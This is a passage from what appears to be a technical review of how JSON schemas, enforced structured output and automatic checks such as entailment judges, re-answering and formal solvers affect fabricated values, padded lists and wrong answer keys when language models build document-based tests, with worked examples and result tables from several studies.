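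Asking for a format may make answers worse because it shortens the reasoning. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted reply was shorter than the free one. Correct answers most often turned into wrong ones where the length changed most. Shorter reasoning would also explain why, when asked for a format, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points in one study on competition problems, which need long solutions, but gained 4.2 in Verma's test of school problems.

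Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost as well when the prompt asked for a format, and enforcing JSON did not hurt them on average. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell 59 points when the software enforced XML, and the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

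Model size does not reliably predict these problems. In Matveev's test of 21 models, enforcement raised the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 0% to 75% on the first attempt, but lowered the very large Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35%. The test had only four tasks, each repeated ten times, so these percentages are rough. All four tasks supplied the values in the prompt, so difficult reasoning cannot explain the drop.

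### Letting the model reason before it fills the form

A builder can keep the benefits of valid JSON and avoid much of the loss by letting the model reason first. Suppose an item asks how much rent Ana Ruiz will pay over the 12 months of her lease. As in Majurski and Matuszek's format for open-ended questions, the reasoning should come before the answer:

```
{"evidence": "The tenant shall pay a monthly rent of $1,850.",
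 "reasoning": "12 months at $1,850 per month is $22,200.",
 "answer": 22200}
```

Adding a reasoning field to the JSON is sometimes not enough to keep answers accurate. Nguyen and colleagues gave models four names and asked them to join the last letters. With a reasoning field inside enforced JSON, Llama3-8B got 2.0% right. When it reasoned in ordinary text and the software enforced JSON only for the final answer, it got 71.0%. Most of the other models did better this way too, though Qwen3-8B did slightly better with everything inside the JSON. The switch added fewer than 15 tokens.

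Another option is to use two calls, one to answer in free text and one to put that answer into the schema. Ray (2026) recommends this approach for small models in *The Constraint Tax* ("reason free, constrain late"). Compared with answering directly in the required format, using two calls improved accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning mode improved accuracy in 43 but lowered it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. It also gives the model another chance to miscopy a figure, so a program should check that the value in the JSON also occurs in the free-text answer.

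Reasoning first probably matters less for slots that only need a value copied from the document. Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction, though they did not test it. Format can still affect these tasks. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues tested 13 open models on filling slots and finding names in text. Scores varied by 2 to 46 points depending on whether the prompt asked for JSON, XML or simple name-value pairs.

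Narrow rules for a slot can also correct mistakes. In the last-letters task, one model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya". With a rule requiring exactly four letters, it wrote "oyaa". Such rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, but they work only if the builder knows something about the answer in advance and the rule allows the correct answer. A schema that requires a whole number for the rent would exclude $1,850.50. If a rule requires a value that the document does not contain, the model may invent one.

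These results don't support one setting for every model. Verma found that generation took only 1.05 to 1.27 times as long with enforcement, so speed is rarely a reason to avoid it. A builder could run the chosen model with and without enforcement on a few dozen documents whose values people have already checked. Ray recommends reporting how often the output fits the schema, how often the answer is right, and how often a valid output is wrong. For an answer key, the number of wrong values in valid records matters most, because a program can detect and rerun a failed record but can't tell when a valid record has the wrong rent.

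## Whether a schema stops a model from inventing values

A schema can reduce invention by leaving no field for extra remarks. But it can also cause invention by requiring a value that the document doesn't contain, so that the model has to either make something up or break the format. Whether a schema reduces invented values therefore depends on whether it lets the model mark a value as missing, and on whether the model does so.

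### Evidence that narrowing helps

The evidence that a schema reduces invented values is modest. In *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, Mehenni and Zouaq (2024) tried to keep two small models, Phi-3 and Zephyr-7B, to the contents of hospital notes. They used SNOMED CT, a medical ontology, which is a catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. A program tagged the concepts in each note, such as "electrocardiogram". For each concept, the model then had to summarise the relevant information from the note in a short sentence or answer "N/A".

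As the model wrote, the software kept ten candidate versions and scored them after every ten tokens. A version scored higher if it mentioned concepts that the ontology connects with the one in the prompt, or if it shared word pairs with the note. The ontology therefore only favoured some wordings, whereas constrained decoding rules some out completely. A separate model estimated how well the note supported each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

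| How the software chose the text | Phi-3 | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Several candidates, no ontology | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Several candidates, scored with the ontology and the note | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The middle row is the fairest baseline because that method also keeps several candidates. The gain over it is 0.05 for Phi-3 and 0.03 for Zephyr. All three methods used the same concept-by-concept prompts, so the table doesn't show whether such prompts work better than free writing.

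Mehenni and Zouaq also compared their full method with an ordinary one-pass summary. The share of medical concepts in the summary that did not occur in the notes fell from 45.7% to 38.0% for Phi-3, but only from 45.4% to 43.8% for Zephyr. No doctor checked either result. Favouring wording from the note may also make an answer look better supported to an automatic judge, even if it is no more accurate.

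Newer models still invent many values when they are given a schema. *Select-And-Extract* (Tang and Han, 2026) adds a step to RAG in which a model turns the retrieved passages into a table before it answers. The prompt includes three example schemas that the model may adapt (for separate facts, comparisons and sequences of events), each with a column for an exact quotation. On questions about company filings, a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 81.1% of the rows that Qwen3.5-9B wrote as faithful to the passages and 13.9% as hallucinated. The other 5.0% had partial support or faulty reasoning.

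The audit did not include tables written without the example schemas, so it doesn't show whether the schemas made the 13.9% better or worse. When Tang and Han measured final answers without the schemas, average accuracy over three tests fell by about 3 percentage points, but accuracy on the company filings, where the judge had counted hallucinations, stayed at 71.33%.

Enforcing a schema doesn't seem to help either. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Gemini models on extracting data from about 1,200 images, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider's structured-output mode. All six got fewer values right in the structured-output mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. This agrees with the mixed results on enforcement in the previous section, but it is weak evidence about invention because the measure counts the expected values in a reply and doesn't penalise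 extra ones. A model could fill in fields that should be empty without losing marks.

### Most wrong values can come from empty fields

Those extra values can make up most of the errors. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) describes a dataset about research funding in the UK and sorts 60 errors that a model made when extracting it. In 47 of them, the model gave a value where the correct entry was null. In four, it returned null although the text had an answer. In the other nine, its value differed from the human annotation, mostly through rounding or small disagreements about duration.

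Of the 47 unwanted values, 26 were entirely made up, which this report calls fabrications. The other 21 were grounded errors. Of these, 17 belonged to another field, as when the model gave a programme's total funding as its maximum award, and four came from the document's metadata or an unrelated passage. The model could clearly return null, since it sometimes did so wrongly.

For a test builder, the damage depends on how often a field is empty. Suppose a fraction q of the documents lack the value, and the model fills an empty slot with probability f. Assume that it reads every stated value correctly, and that the builder drops questions whose slots are null. Then:

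```
share of invented answers = (q × f) / (q × f + 1 - q)
```

If a model invents a value for 10% of empty slots and 5% of inspection notices have no fine, about 0.5% of the questions about fines will have invented answers. If 80% of notices report no appeal, about 29% of the questions about appeals will have invented answers, because the test leaves out correct nulls but keeps invented dates. To keep the share of invented answers equally low, the model has to invent values much less often for a rarely filled field than for one that nearly always has a value.

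### The same question in three formats

Usman designed *PhantomFill* to measure what happens when a field has no answer. The main experiment uses 40 social-media posts. Each post comes with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The question is how people are reacting, which the counts alone cannot settle. Each model answered in three formats:

- In prose, it wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no replies to go on.
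- In JSON with an escape value, it could enter "insufficient_evidence" in fields with a fixed list of options, and null in text fields and lists.
- In JSON with required fields, it had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, give a minimum number of themes and quote a representative reaction.

The input and question stayed the same across formats, so any difference in the outputs comes from the format. Code marked the JSON outputs by checking whether they contained anything other than an escape value. A judge model marked the prose outputs, and a second judge from another company agreed with it 93% of the time. In a control condition, the posts came with three replies that all supported the same answer, so a definite answer was correct.

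The table shows the percentage of replies that made something up. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused all 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
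| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, never when it had an escape value for missing information, and every time when the fields were required. In one answer with required fields, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. The model could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, so the required fields caused the invention.

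Usman concludes more generally that the form itself causes hallucination. The table supports this less well for the other models. Seven of the 13 made up reactions in more than 90% of their prose replies, so required fields could hardly raise that rate. The rate rose by more than 20 points from prose to required fields for only two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 E4B. Most of the small models answered an unanswerable question whatever the format.

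The best example of a schema reducing invention is Gemma 4 26B, which made up reactions in 88% of prose replies but in 60% of JSON replies when the schema included an escape value. The same schema raised the smaller Gemma's rate from 65% to 92%. Because the effect can differ even between models from the same family, a builder can't assume that a schema with an escape value is safer than prose.

### When models ignore the escape value

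The open models might have overlooked the escape value because it appeared only in the prompt. Usman therefore repeated the test on five of them with constrained decoding, which guarantees that the software can pick the escape value. All five still invented reactions in each of their 40 trials and never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two used it for a fourth field, the level of controversy, 12 times in total.

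Usman takes this pattern to mean that the models use the escape value only where doing so has no downside. A simpler explanation is that the models may have been able to guess one field but not the other, since thousands of likes suggest a positive reaction but reveal little about controversy. Either way, adding an escape value to the schema wasn't enough to stop the models from inventing values.

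Telling the model not to guess wasn't reliable either. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut the rate of invented values from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose. With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0%, but only because it returned null in every field. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided inventing values with or without the instruction. This part had only ten trials per model, so it can show a large effect but not a precise rate.

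A second set of inputs shows which fields are most dangerous. Usman wrote 20 customer-support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but with the note that nobody had transcribed the call. This time GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or with an escape value, but it invented something in every required form. How often it did so differed a lot by field:

| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
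|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Fixed list of options | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 used text fields for replies such as "no quote available", which a fixed list doesn't allow unless it includes an option for missing information. The main measure counts a whole form as a fabrication if even one field is invented, so a 100% rate doesn't mean that every value was made up.

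None of the three Claude models invented anything about these customers. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill in the required form in all 20 trials and explained why in prose. Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every form correctly, so the refusals were not due to general caution.

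Usman calls broken forms a "refusal tax" because software that expects a completed form may crash. The problem is minor for someone building an answer key, because a refusal only removes questions from the test.

### How far these results reach

*PhantomFill* deliberately uses inputs that don't contain the answer, so its rates apply only to fields that should be left empty. A model with a 100% rate might still produce a good answer key from documents where every field has a value. The inputs also contain hints that make a guess plausible. A customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts may well be frustrated, and a person filling in the form might write that. An answer key should still leave the field empty, because the ticket doesn't state the customer's mood. A lease that omits the pet deposit gives no similar hint about the amount, so the rate for such fields could be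 lower.

How often a model invents values can depend heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up reactions to 90% of the posts when the fields were required, but made up nothing about the customers. This may be because the ticket form asked for a customer's exact words, while the post form asked for a summary of a crowd's reactions. Roig's tests on invented leases and other business documents, described earlier, also found that fabrication rates vary widely between models. Both results are strong reasons to test the particular model on the particular kind of document.

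Usman worked alone, tested two subjects in English, and accessed the commercial models through their companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. The tests don't include the newest models, but Usman has released the generator, the scoring code and more than 4,500 outputs, so others can repeat the experiment with current models.

Usman overstates the case in writing that a tool that flags every required fixed-list field without an escape value would have caught every case of 100% fabrication. The tool would have caught GPT-5.5's failures, but not those of the six open models that reached 100% with an escape value in the schema.

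### Minimum list lengths

A document may also contain only part of what a field requires. For example, the inspection schema might require at least three violations when the Delmar Foods notice lists only two. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel tested this on 558 real documents, including e-mails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. They knew how many true items each document contained, from none to six, and asked eight open-weight models to list them under different instructions about length.

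Barali and Paudel registered their main hypotheses before the full run, which prevents researchers from choosing the most favorable comparison afterwards. The results below cover documents with fewer true items than the three or five requested. A list counts as too long if it has more entries than the document has true items, not counting placeholders such as "N/A". The last column covers only documents with at least one true item.

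| Instruction about length | Lists that were too long | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to" the number, in the prompt | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly" the number, in the prompt | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum in the schema, with a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced by the software | 90.1% | 8.6% |
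| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Showing a minimum in the schema raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. Because models often list too many items even without a minimum, Barali and Paudel also looked at documents for which a model had listed exactly the right number without any instruction. When the schema showed a minimum, 35.2% of those lists became too long, compared with 5.0% when it showed a maximum. Simply having a number in the schema therefore doesn't explain the extra items.

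The 90.1% for enforcement is less surprising, because the software prevents the model from ending the list until it has enough entries. Adding an "N/A" option lowered the figure only to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option and still padded 83% and 90% of their lists. Larger models padded less, but even Gemma 4 31B padded 30%.

A minimum of three or five is rare in practice. Barali and Paudel found that among lists of text or objects in 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry, but only 0.3% required two or more. On 105 documents with no true items, the models listed something 34.9% of the time without a minimum, 42.3% with a minimum of one in the schema and 82.4% when the software enforced it. The "N/A" option worked well here, lowering the figure to 30.0%.

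### Padding that passes the checks

Most of the padding was real text from the document. One e-mail asked the recipient only how much time he expected to spend on certain matters. When the schema required at least three requests, Qwen3.5-9B listed that question, a remark that the accountants knew the answer would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". For a receipt with one product, it also listed "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" as purchases.

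A source check often misses these errors because the entries come from the document. When the schema set a minimum number of entries, about 47% of all the extra entries appeared word for word in the document. The check caught nearly all of the invented entries, which made up between a quarter and a third of the extras, but it also rejected about a fifth of the true items, mostly because the model had reworded them.

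*PhantomFill* and *Demystifying Funding* found more outright invention, probably because documents differ in how much plausible text they offer to copy. A post without replies contains no reaction to copy, while an e-mail has many sentences that could pass as requests. Barali and Paudel cite two earlier audits that fit this explanation. Han and colleagues found that at most 4.3% of GPT-4's extraction errors were text that didn't occur in the input. Qian found that about 66% of the unwanted entries from security reports were real names from the wrong context and only 1.2% had no support at all.

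A padded list can spoil several questions. If the third "violation" in the Delmar Foods record is "had not filed an appeal", a question about what the inspectors found will have a wrong answer, and a question about the number of violations will have the answer three instead of two.

Retrying can make the problem worse. When a reply breaks the schema, many software libraries send it back to the model with an error message. Barali and Paudel did this with lists shorter than the schema's minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists that were too long rose from 10.0% before the retry to 69.0% after it. For the much larger Kimi K3, it rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The error message repeated the minimum, so the models added items to meet it. Retries like this turn a correct short list into a wrong one that passes validation.

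Longer reasoning didn't prevent padding. When the schema set a minimum number of items, Qwen3.5-9B produced overlong lists 81–83% of the time with its reasoning mode on, compared with 43–47% with it off. In nearly nine out of ten of the cases with reasoning on, the model's reasoning included a phrase about the document having too few items, but the model still padded the list.

Barali and Paudel count padding as a failure because the prompt asks for the requests in the document, while the schema's author set the three-item minimum before seeing it. They accept in part the objection that the models were only following instructions, since the schema did ask for three items. For an answer key this matters little, because "Thanks, Alan" is a wrong answer whichever instruction the model was following.

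The study is more solid than *PhantomFill* in several ways. It uses real documents with some true answers, and its two authors each counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the answer lists. Their counts matched the lists for 35 and 38 documents. The main gap is that the study tested only open-weight models, not closed commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. Six further open models on hosted services, some very large, all lengthened their lists when given a minimum. Commercial models may well do better, since GPT-5.5 padded only 3 of 20 complaint lists in *PhantomFill*.

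### Null, missing and present

Reducing invented values also requires a clear way to record that a value is absent. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish three states in *ExtractBench*. A field is present if it has a value, null if the output explicitly marks it as empty, and missing if the output doesn't contain the field at all. Two records of the Delmar Foods notice show the difference:

```
{"fine_usd": 2400, "appeal_date": null}
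{"fine_usd": 2400}
```

The first record marks the appeal date as not found. In the second, the date could be missing because the model found none, overlooked the field or stopped early. A program that treats both as empty loses this distinction.

Some scoring methods treat a missing field as null. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), at the software company LlamaIndex, use this method in a separate benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, so a model gets credit for leaving out a field that is blank in the document. This is reasonable for a customer who only wants the right data, but it can reward a model for stopping early. Zhang and colleagues describe filling in blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. Their main score combines these errors with misread values and lost rows, though, so it doesn't measure how often models invent values. It also ranks LlamaIndex's own product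 first.

When software enforces a schema with required fields, the model can't leave one out. Ferguson and colleagues suggest this is one reason structured-output modes did badly on their long schemas, where valid replies fell from 107 of 210 to 77. With the schema only in the prompt, a model that had trouble with a field could skip it or write null. They didn't test this explanation separately, and part of the fall occurred because every provider's structured-output mode rejected the résumé schema.

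Null itself can mean two things. The Delmar Foods notice states that the company had not appealed by 30 April, while another notice might not mention appeals at all. A schema can keep these apart:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "appeal_quote":  {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "appeal_status": {"enum": ["filed", "not filed", "not stated"]},
   "appeal_date":   {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"},
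   "violations":    {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}},
 "required": ["appeal_quote", "appeal_status",
              "appeal_date", "violations"]}
```

For Delmar Foods, the correct status is "not filed", with the sentence about 30 April as the quotation and null as the date. A builder could then ask whether the company had appealed by 30 April and have evidence for the answer "no". If the status is "not stated", the builder should drop the question or have a person confirm that the notice doesn't mention an appeal. None of these experiments tested this design. The reason for it is that a null alone doesn't show whether the notice states that no appeal was filed or doesn't mention one.

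### Rules for writing the schema

The experiments support some rules for schemas much better than others:

- **Give every fixed list an escape value.** GPT-5.5's drop from 100% to 0% in *PhantomFill* is strong evidence for this, at least for models that use the option. The results for small open models show that it often isn't enough.
- **Require each field but allow null.** A missing field then signals a failed reply, which a program can rerun. This rests on the distinction that Ferguson and colleagues draw, not on an experiment. If a long schema overwhelms the model, splitting it into several shorter ones is probably safer than making the fields optional.
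- **Set no minimum list length, not even one.** *Padding to k* supports this directly for open models. A maximum did little harm to precision there, but it made models leave out more true items.
- **Accept short lists.** If a minimum has to stay, a line that allows fewer items removes the padding on average but costs some true items. A program can safely retry a reply with a broken bracket, but it shouldn't send back a list for being short.
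- **Convert hedges to null.** GPT-5.5 avoided inventing quotations by writing "no quote available" in a text field. Without a filter, that phrase could become the stored answer to a question.
- **Don't rely on the prompt to prevent guessing.** An instruction not to infer sentiment failed for four of six models when the fields were required. The evidence is thin, with ten trials per model, but changing the schema costs almost nothing.

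Even a well-written schema needs testing on documents where the builder knows the fields are empty. Forty documents, the number in most of Usman's tests, may be too few. If a model invents nothing in 40 trials, its true rate of invention could still be about 7%. In the earlier example, where 80% of notices lack an appeal date, about 22% of the stored dates would then be invented. If the model invents nothing in 300 trials, the rate is probably below 1%, and the share of stored dates that are invented is probably below about 4%.

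## Whether automatic checks and human reviewers catch wrong answer keys

Some test builders don't let a model write questions. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their 200 questions on electric power systems by hand, because a model's questions can reflect its own assumptions and habits of reasoning. If a model has learned something false, it may write a question that assumes it is true, store the matching answer, and fail to detect the error when it checks its own work.

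One of the study's questions shows how this could happen. It describes a power line without losses, with voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 on a relative scale at its two ends, and asks which way active power flows. The direction can't be determined from these voltages alone because it depends on their phase angles. A model that assumes power always flows from the higher voltage to the lower would still name a direction. If that model had written the key, every model that correctly declined to answer would lose a mark. This is a realistic worry because the ten models in the study handled only 41% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 78% of the answerable ones.

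Python programs computed the numerical answers. The researchers don't report how often their two independently prepared sets of reference answers differed, which would have been a useful measure of how often specialists get such questions wrong.

The argument for having people write the questions is weaker when the document states the answer. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 19 of 30 questions about the layout of standard power networks from memory, and 29 of 30 once it had a verified list of the connections. A model that is given the document when it writes questions has the same advantage. Few companies could have two specialists write every question about their own contracts, so most test builders have a model draft the questions and then try to catch its mistakes.

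The available checks detect very different errors. Take this faulty item about the Delmar Foods notice, which reports no appeal:

```
{"question": "How many days after the inspection did Delmar Foods appeal?",
 "answer": 49,
 "quote": "The company had not filed an appeal by 30 April."}
```

### Format and source checks

A format check accepts this item because 49 is a number and all the fields are present. Format rules can catch some errors of meaning if the schema specifies which kinds of things can go together. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract statements from 2,000 papers, each with a supporting quotation. One statement might be that the climate model CESM2 has the component CAM6. If Gemini reverses the two names, a program rejects the statement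 because the schema doesn't allow a component to contain a model.

The schema check removed 11,050 of 39,964 statements, but the share of correct statements only rose from 94.05% to 94.29%. About 93% of the rejected statements were correct but did not fit the schema. Format checks are a poor way to find wrong answers, although the next program needs them to run.

The source check, which looks for the quotation in the document, also accepts the Delmar Foods item. The quotation is exact, and the check, like the matching formula in *YourBench*, does not examine the answer. Padding copied from an e-mail passes for the same reason.

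When a quotation fails the check, the cause is often harmless. Acharya and colleagues counted a quotation as unmatched if its similarity to the paper's text was below 80%. They found that 7.7% of quotations were unmatched, but only 1.4% were once they excluded passages about tables and figures. With a threshold of 70%, the rates were 6.1% and 0.6%. Gemini had read the PDFs directly, while a different program had converted them to text for the check, and the two often rendered tables differently. A builder whose documents contain many tables should therefore look at some of the rejected items before concluding that the model invents quotations.

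The final share of correct statements was 98.96% with or without the source check. This is weak evidence about the check's value, because the model that judged whether each statement was correct saw only the statement and its quotation. If Gemini had invented both and they were consistent with each other, the judge would have counted the statement as correct.

### Asking a model whether the passage supports the answer

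An entailment check tests whether the passage, if true, makes the answer true. This is the first check that should reject the Delmar Foods item, since a sentence about an appeal that had not happened can't support an answer that gives a number of days. A language model usually has to make this judgment, so the quality of the check depends on that model.

Acharya and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this check, a smaller model than the one that extracted the statements. It rejected 4,573 of the 27,900 statements that had passed the earlier checks, and the share of correct statements rose from 94.72% to 98.96%. The check cost about $3, compared with about $400 for the extraction. But they also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a very similar prompt, to measure the share of correct statements, so part of the improvement may just reflect the model's tendency to give the same judgment both times.

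Human labels provide better evidence. Three people with doctorates in related fields judged 1,000 statements taken from the output before any filtering. At least two of the three accepted 625 of the 631 statements that later passed every check (99.0%). A majority also accepted 79% of the statements that the entailment check rejected, so the check discarded almost four good statements for every bad one.

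A test builder can tolerate losing good items because the generator can write more, but the losses may still change the test. In one rejected case, the quotation mentioned the land component's upgrade to CLM4.0 but not the climate model that component belonged to, which was clear from the rest of the paper. If the check removes items like this, the test will contain fewer questions that require reading more than one sentence.

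Other judges accept too many flawed questions. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Llama 3 model's ratings of generated questions with people's ratings. The model gave the top score to 83.7% of the questions that people had marked down because the passage couldn't answer them, and to 93.5% of those marked down because the stored answer didn't fit the question.

Telling the judge what might be wrong helped a little. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier to spot ten types of error, such as a question about something the passage doesn't mention, and added its findings to the judge's prompt. The two rates fell to 71.7% and 81.3%. Larger models were better judges even without the classifier. On a set of answerable and unanswerable reading questions, Llama classified 62.9% correctly and GPT-4o 84.9%. Adding the classifier's findings raised these figures to 67.5% and 86.3%.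 Current models probably do better than GPT-4o, but a builder can't assume that they find nearly all the errors.

Deliberately damaged items test a judge more directly. Šindelář and Bojar's *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* describes a competition at CLEF 2025, a European conference on evaluating language technology. Some systems wrote questions about a text, others answered them, and others scored the answers from 0 to 100. The organisers then shuffled the words of questions or answers, paired answers with the wrong questions, and swapped in unrelated documents. Nearly all of these items should have scored close to zero.

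| Judge | Undamaged items | Shuffled answer or wrong document | Wrong answer, or damaged question (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 33 | 59 and 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 55 | 58 and 59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66 | 13 | 26 and 49 |

The last column combines two tests because the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which scores belong to which test. Either way, Gemma gave more than half marks on average to items that made no sense, and Mistral barely distinguished damaged items from sound ones. Some of the high scores were fair, because a few systems had correctly answered that the text didn't cover the question, but Šindelář and Bojar doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

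In one case, the document was about a political party's election committee, but the question was how bacteria produce human insulin. One system described the process well from general knowledge. Gemma, the judge, scored the answer 95, apparently because it was true, although nothing in the document supported it. This is a serious fault in a judge of document-based keys, and a builder who tested the judge only on ordinary items could easily miss it.

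All three judges were small models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the procedure is easy to repeat. A builder can swap the answers of 100 items so that their keys are wrong, mix them with 100 sound items, and count how many wrong keys the judge accepts and how many sound items it rejects.

### Answering the question again

A judge that sees a proposed answer may agree with it too readily. To avoid this, a builder can give a second model only the passage and the question, then compare its answer with the key. For the Delmar Foods item, a careful reader would answer that the notice reports no appeal, and comparing that answer with the key of 49 would reveal the error. *MDBench* used a version of this check among others, and a reviewer found 87% of the examples that passed to be valid.

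How well this works depends mostly on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose a fraction e of the keys are wrong, the second model reproduces a correct key with probability r, and it reproduces a wrong one with probability s. If the builder keeps only the items on which the two answers match, then:

```
share of wrong keys left = (e × s) / (e × s + (1 - e) × r)
```

With e = 5%, r = 95% and s = 10%, only about 0.6% of the remaining keys are wrong. If s is 60%, the figure is 3.2%, so the check has cut the error rate by less than half. A second copy of the same model is likely to have a high s, especially for errors that come from misleading wording, like the date in the Delmar Foods notice.

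A mismatch also doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the CLEF competition, Šindelář and Bojar measured how much of each reference answer's wording reappeared, in the same order, in other systems' answers. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 57% on questions written by experts and 49% on all questions, including the generated ones. A system that combined Llama and DeepSeek models averaged 40% and 25%. The averages might have been lower with the generated questions included because those questions were harder or badly written, or because their reference answers were wrong.

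The organisers found the generated questions acceptable overall but the answers supplied with them generally very poor, even though the systems had the text. They give no counts. One system simply stored the excerpt it had made the question from as the answer. Such a key would be almost useless for marking, yet the judges gave the system's answers an average of 70.

A panel of models, such as Lu and colleagues' three-model vote described earlier, can lower the chance of a shared mistake, particularly if the models come from different companies. Disagreement within a panel can also point to a wrong answer. When Šindelář and Bojar divided the judges' scores into three bands, pairs of judges agreed on the band for 68–82% of ordinary answers, but for only 43–65% of answers swapped in from other questions.

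Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer key than it seems, though. Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano agreed on 85% of the items with shuffled questions, slightly more often than on ordinary items. Requiring every model to agree also removes sound questions that some models get wrong, and these are often the best questions for separating strong models from weak ones.

### Computation and formal proof

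Code can check a calculation far more reliably than a model can, but it would accept the Delmar Foods answer, because the mistake is in reading the date, not in the subtraction. The programs Chowdhury and colleagues used didn't have this problem because they worked from complete descriptions of each network.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use formal logic to check a model's reading of a document as well. Their items are tasks for agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as an inventory search. The agent has to follow a manual written for people. One example manual, on buying office hardware, requires staff to take an item from the warehouse if it is in stock and to order it only if it isn't. The program builds a task in four steps:

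1. It samples a part of the manual, favouring parts that earlier tasks have covered least, and a model writes a scenario from that part, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock.
2. The model writes checks on the agent's tool calls. The agent has to look at the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker, and it may not create a purchase order.
3. It separately describes the same part of the manual as a set of rules about which action is possible in which situation, and what each action changes.
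4. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, looks for any sequence of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the rules disagree.

Suppose the rules allow an agent to assign a worker only after an inventory search, but the checks don't require the search. The solver will find a sequence that passes the checks but breaks the rules by skipping the search. It also looks for sequences that obey the rules but fail a single check, which may mean the check is too strict. A model then selects which description to correct, and the solver runs again, for up to five rounds.

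Searching for conflicts between the two descriptions is much more thorough than checking whether two models give the same answer, because the search can find conflicts in sequences that nobody thought to try. The program generated 703 tasks from six manuals, and 297 passed the final automatic check. The researchers read all 297 and removed 12 for faults such as requiring an exact string of text where other wording would do, which left 285 tasks in the finished test. They found no case in which both descriptions contained the same invented detail.

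The solver proves only that the two descriptions agree within the 16 steps. It can't compare either description with the manual, because the manual is ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 wrote both descriptions, so it could have misread the same sentence twice, and the repair step could change a correct description to match a wrong one. The human review of all 297 tasks suggests that such errors are rare, though the reviewers were checking their own method. Anand and colleagues state that the method doesn't fully certify compliance with the original document.

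The method suits manuals because their rules translate fairly directly into logic. It would be harder to apply to questions about why a tenant left or what a judge found persuasive, where a person still has to read the passage.

### What human reviewers measure

In the *YourBench* study, 20 trained annotators rated a sample of about 2,000 generated questions, with three independent ratings for each question. By majority vote, about 85% were valid on average, with 96% for questions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 81% for those from Qwen2.5-32B. But o3-mini's questions were the least varied of any model's and Qwen2.5-32B's were the most varied, so choosing a generator by validity alone could produce a test full of routine questions.

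A valid question had to be clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. The listed criteria did not include whether the answer key was correct. A clear question about Ana Ruiz's rent could count as valid even if the key gave $2,000 instead of $1,850. An unclear question could have a correct key, so the share of correct keys might be higher or lower than 85%.

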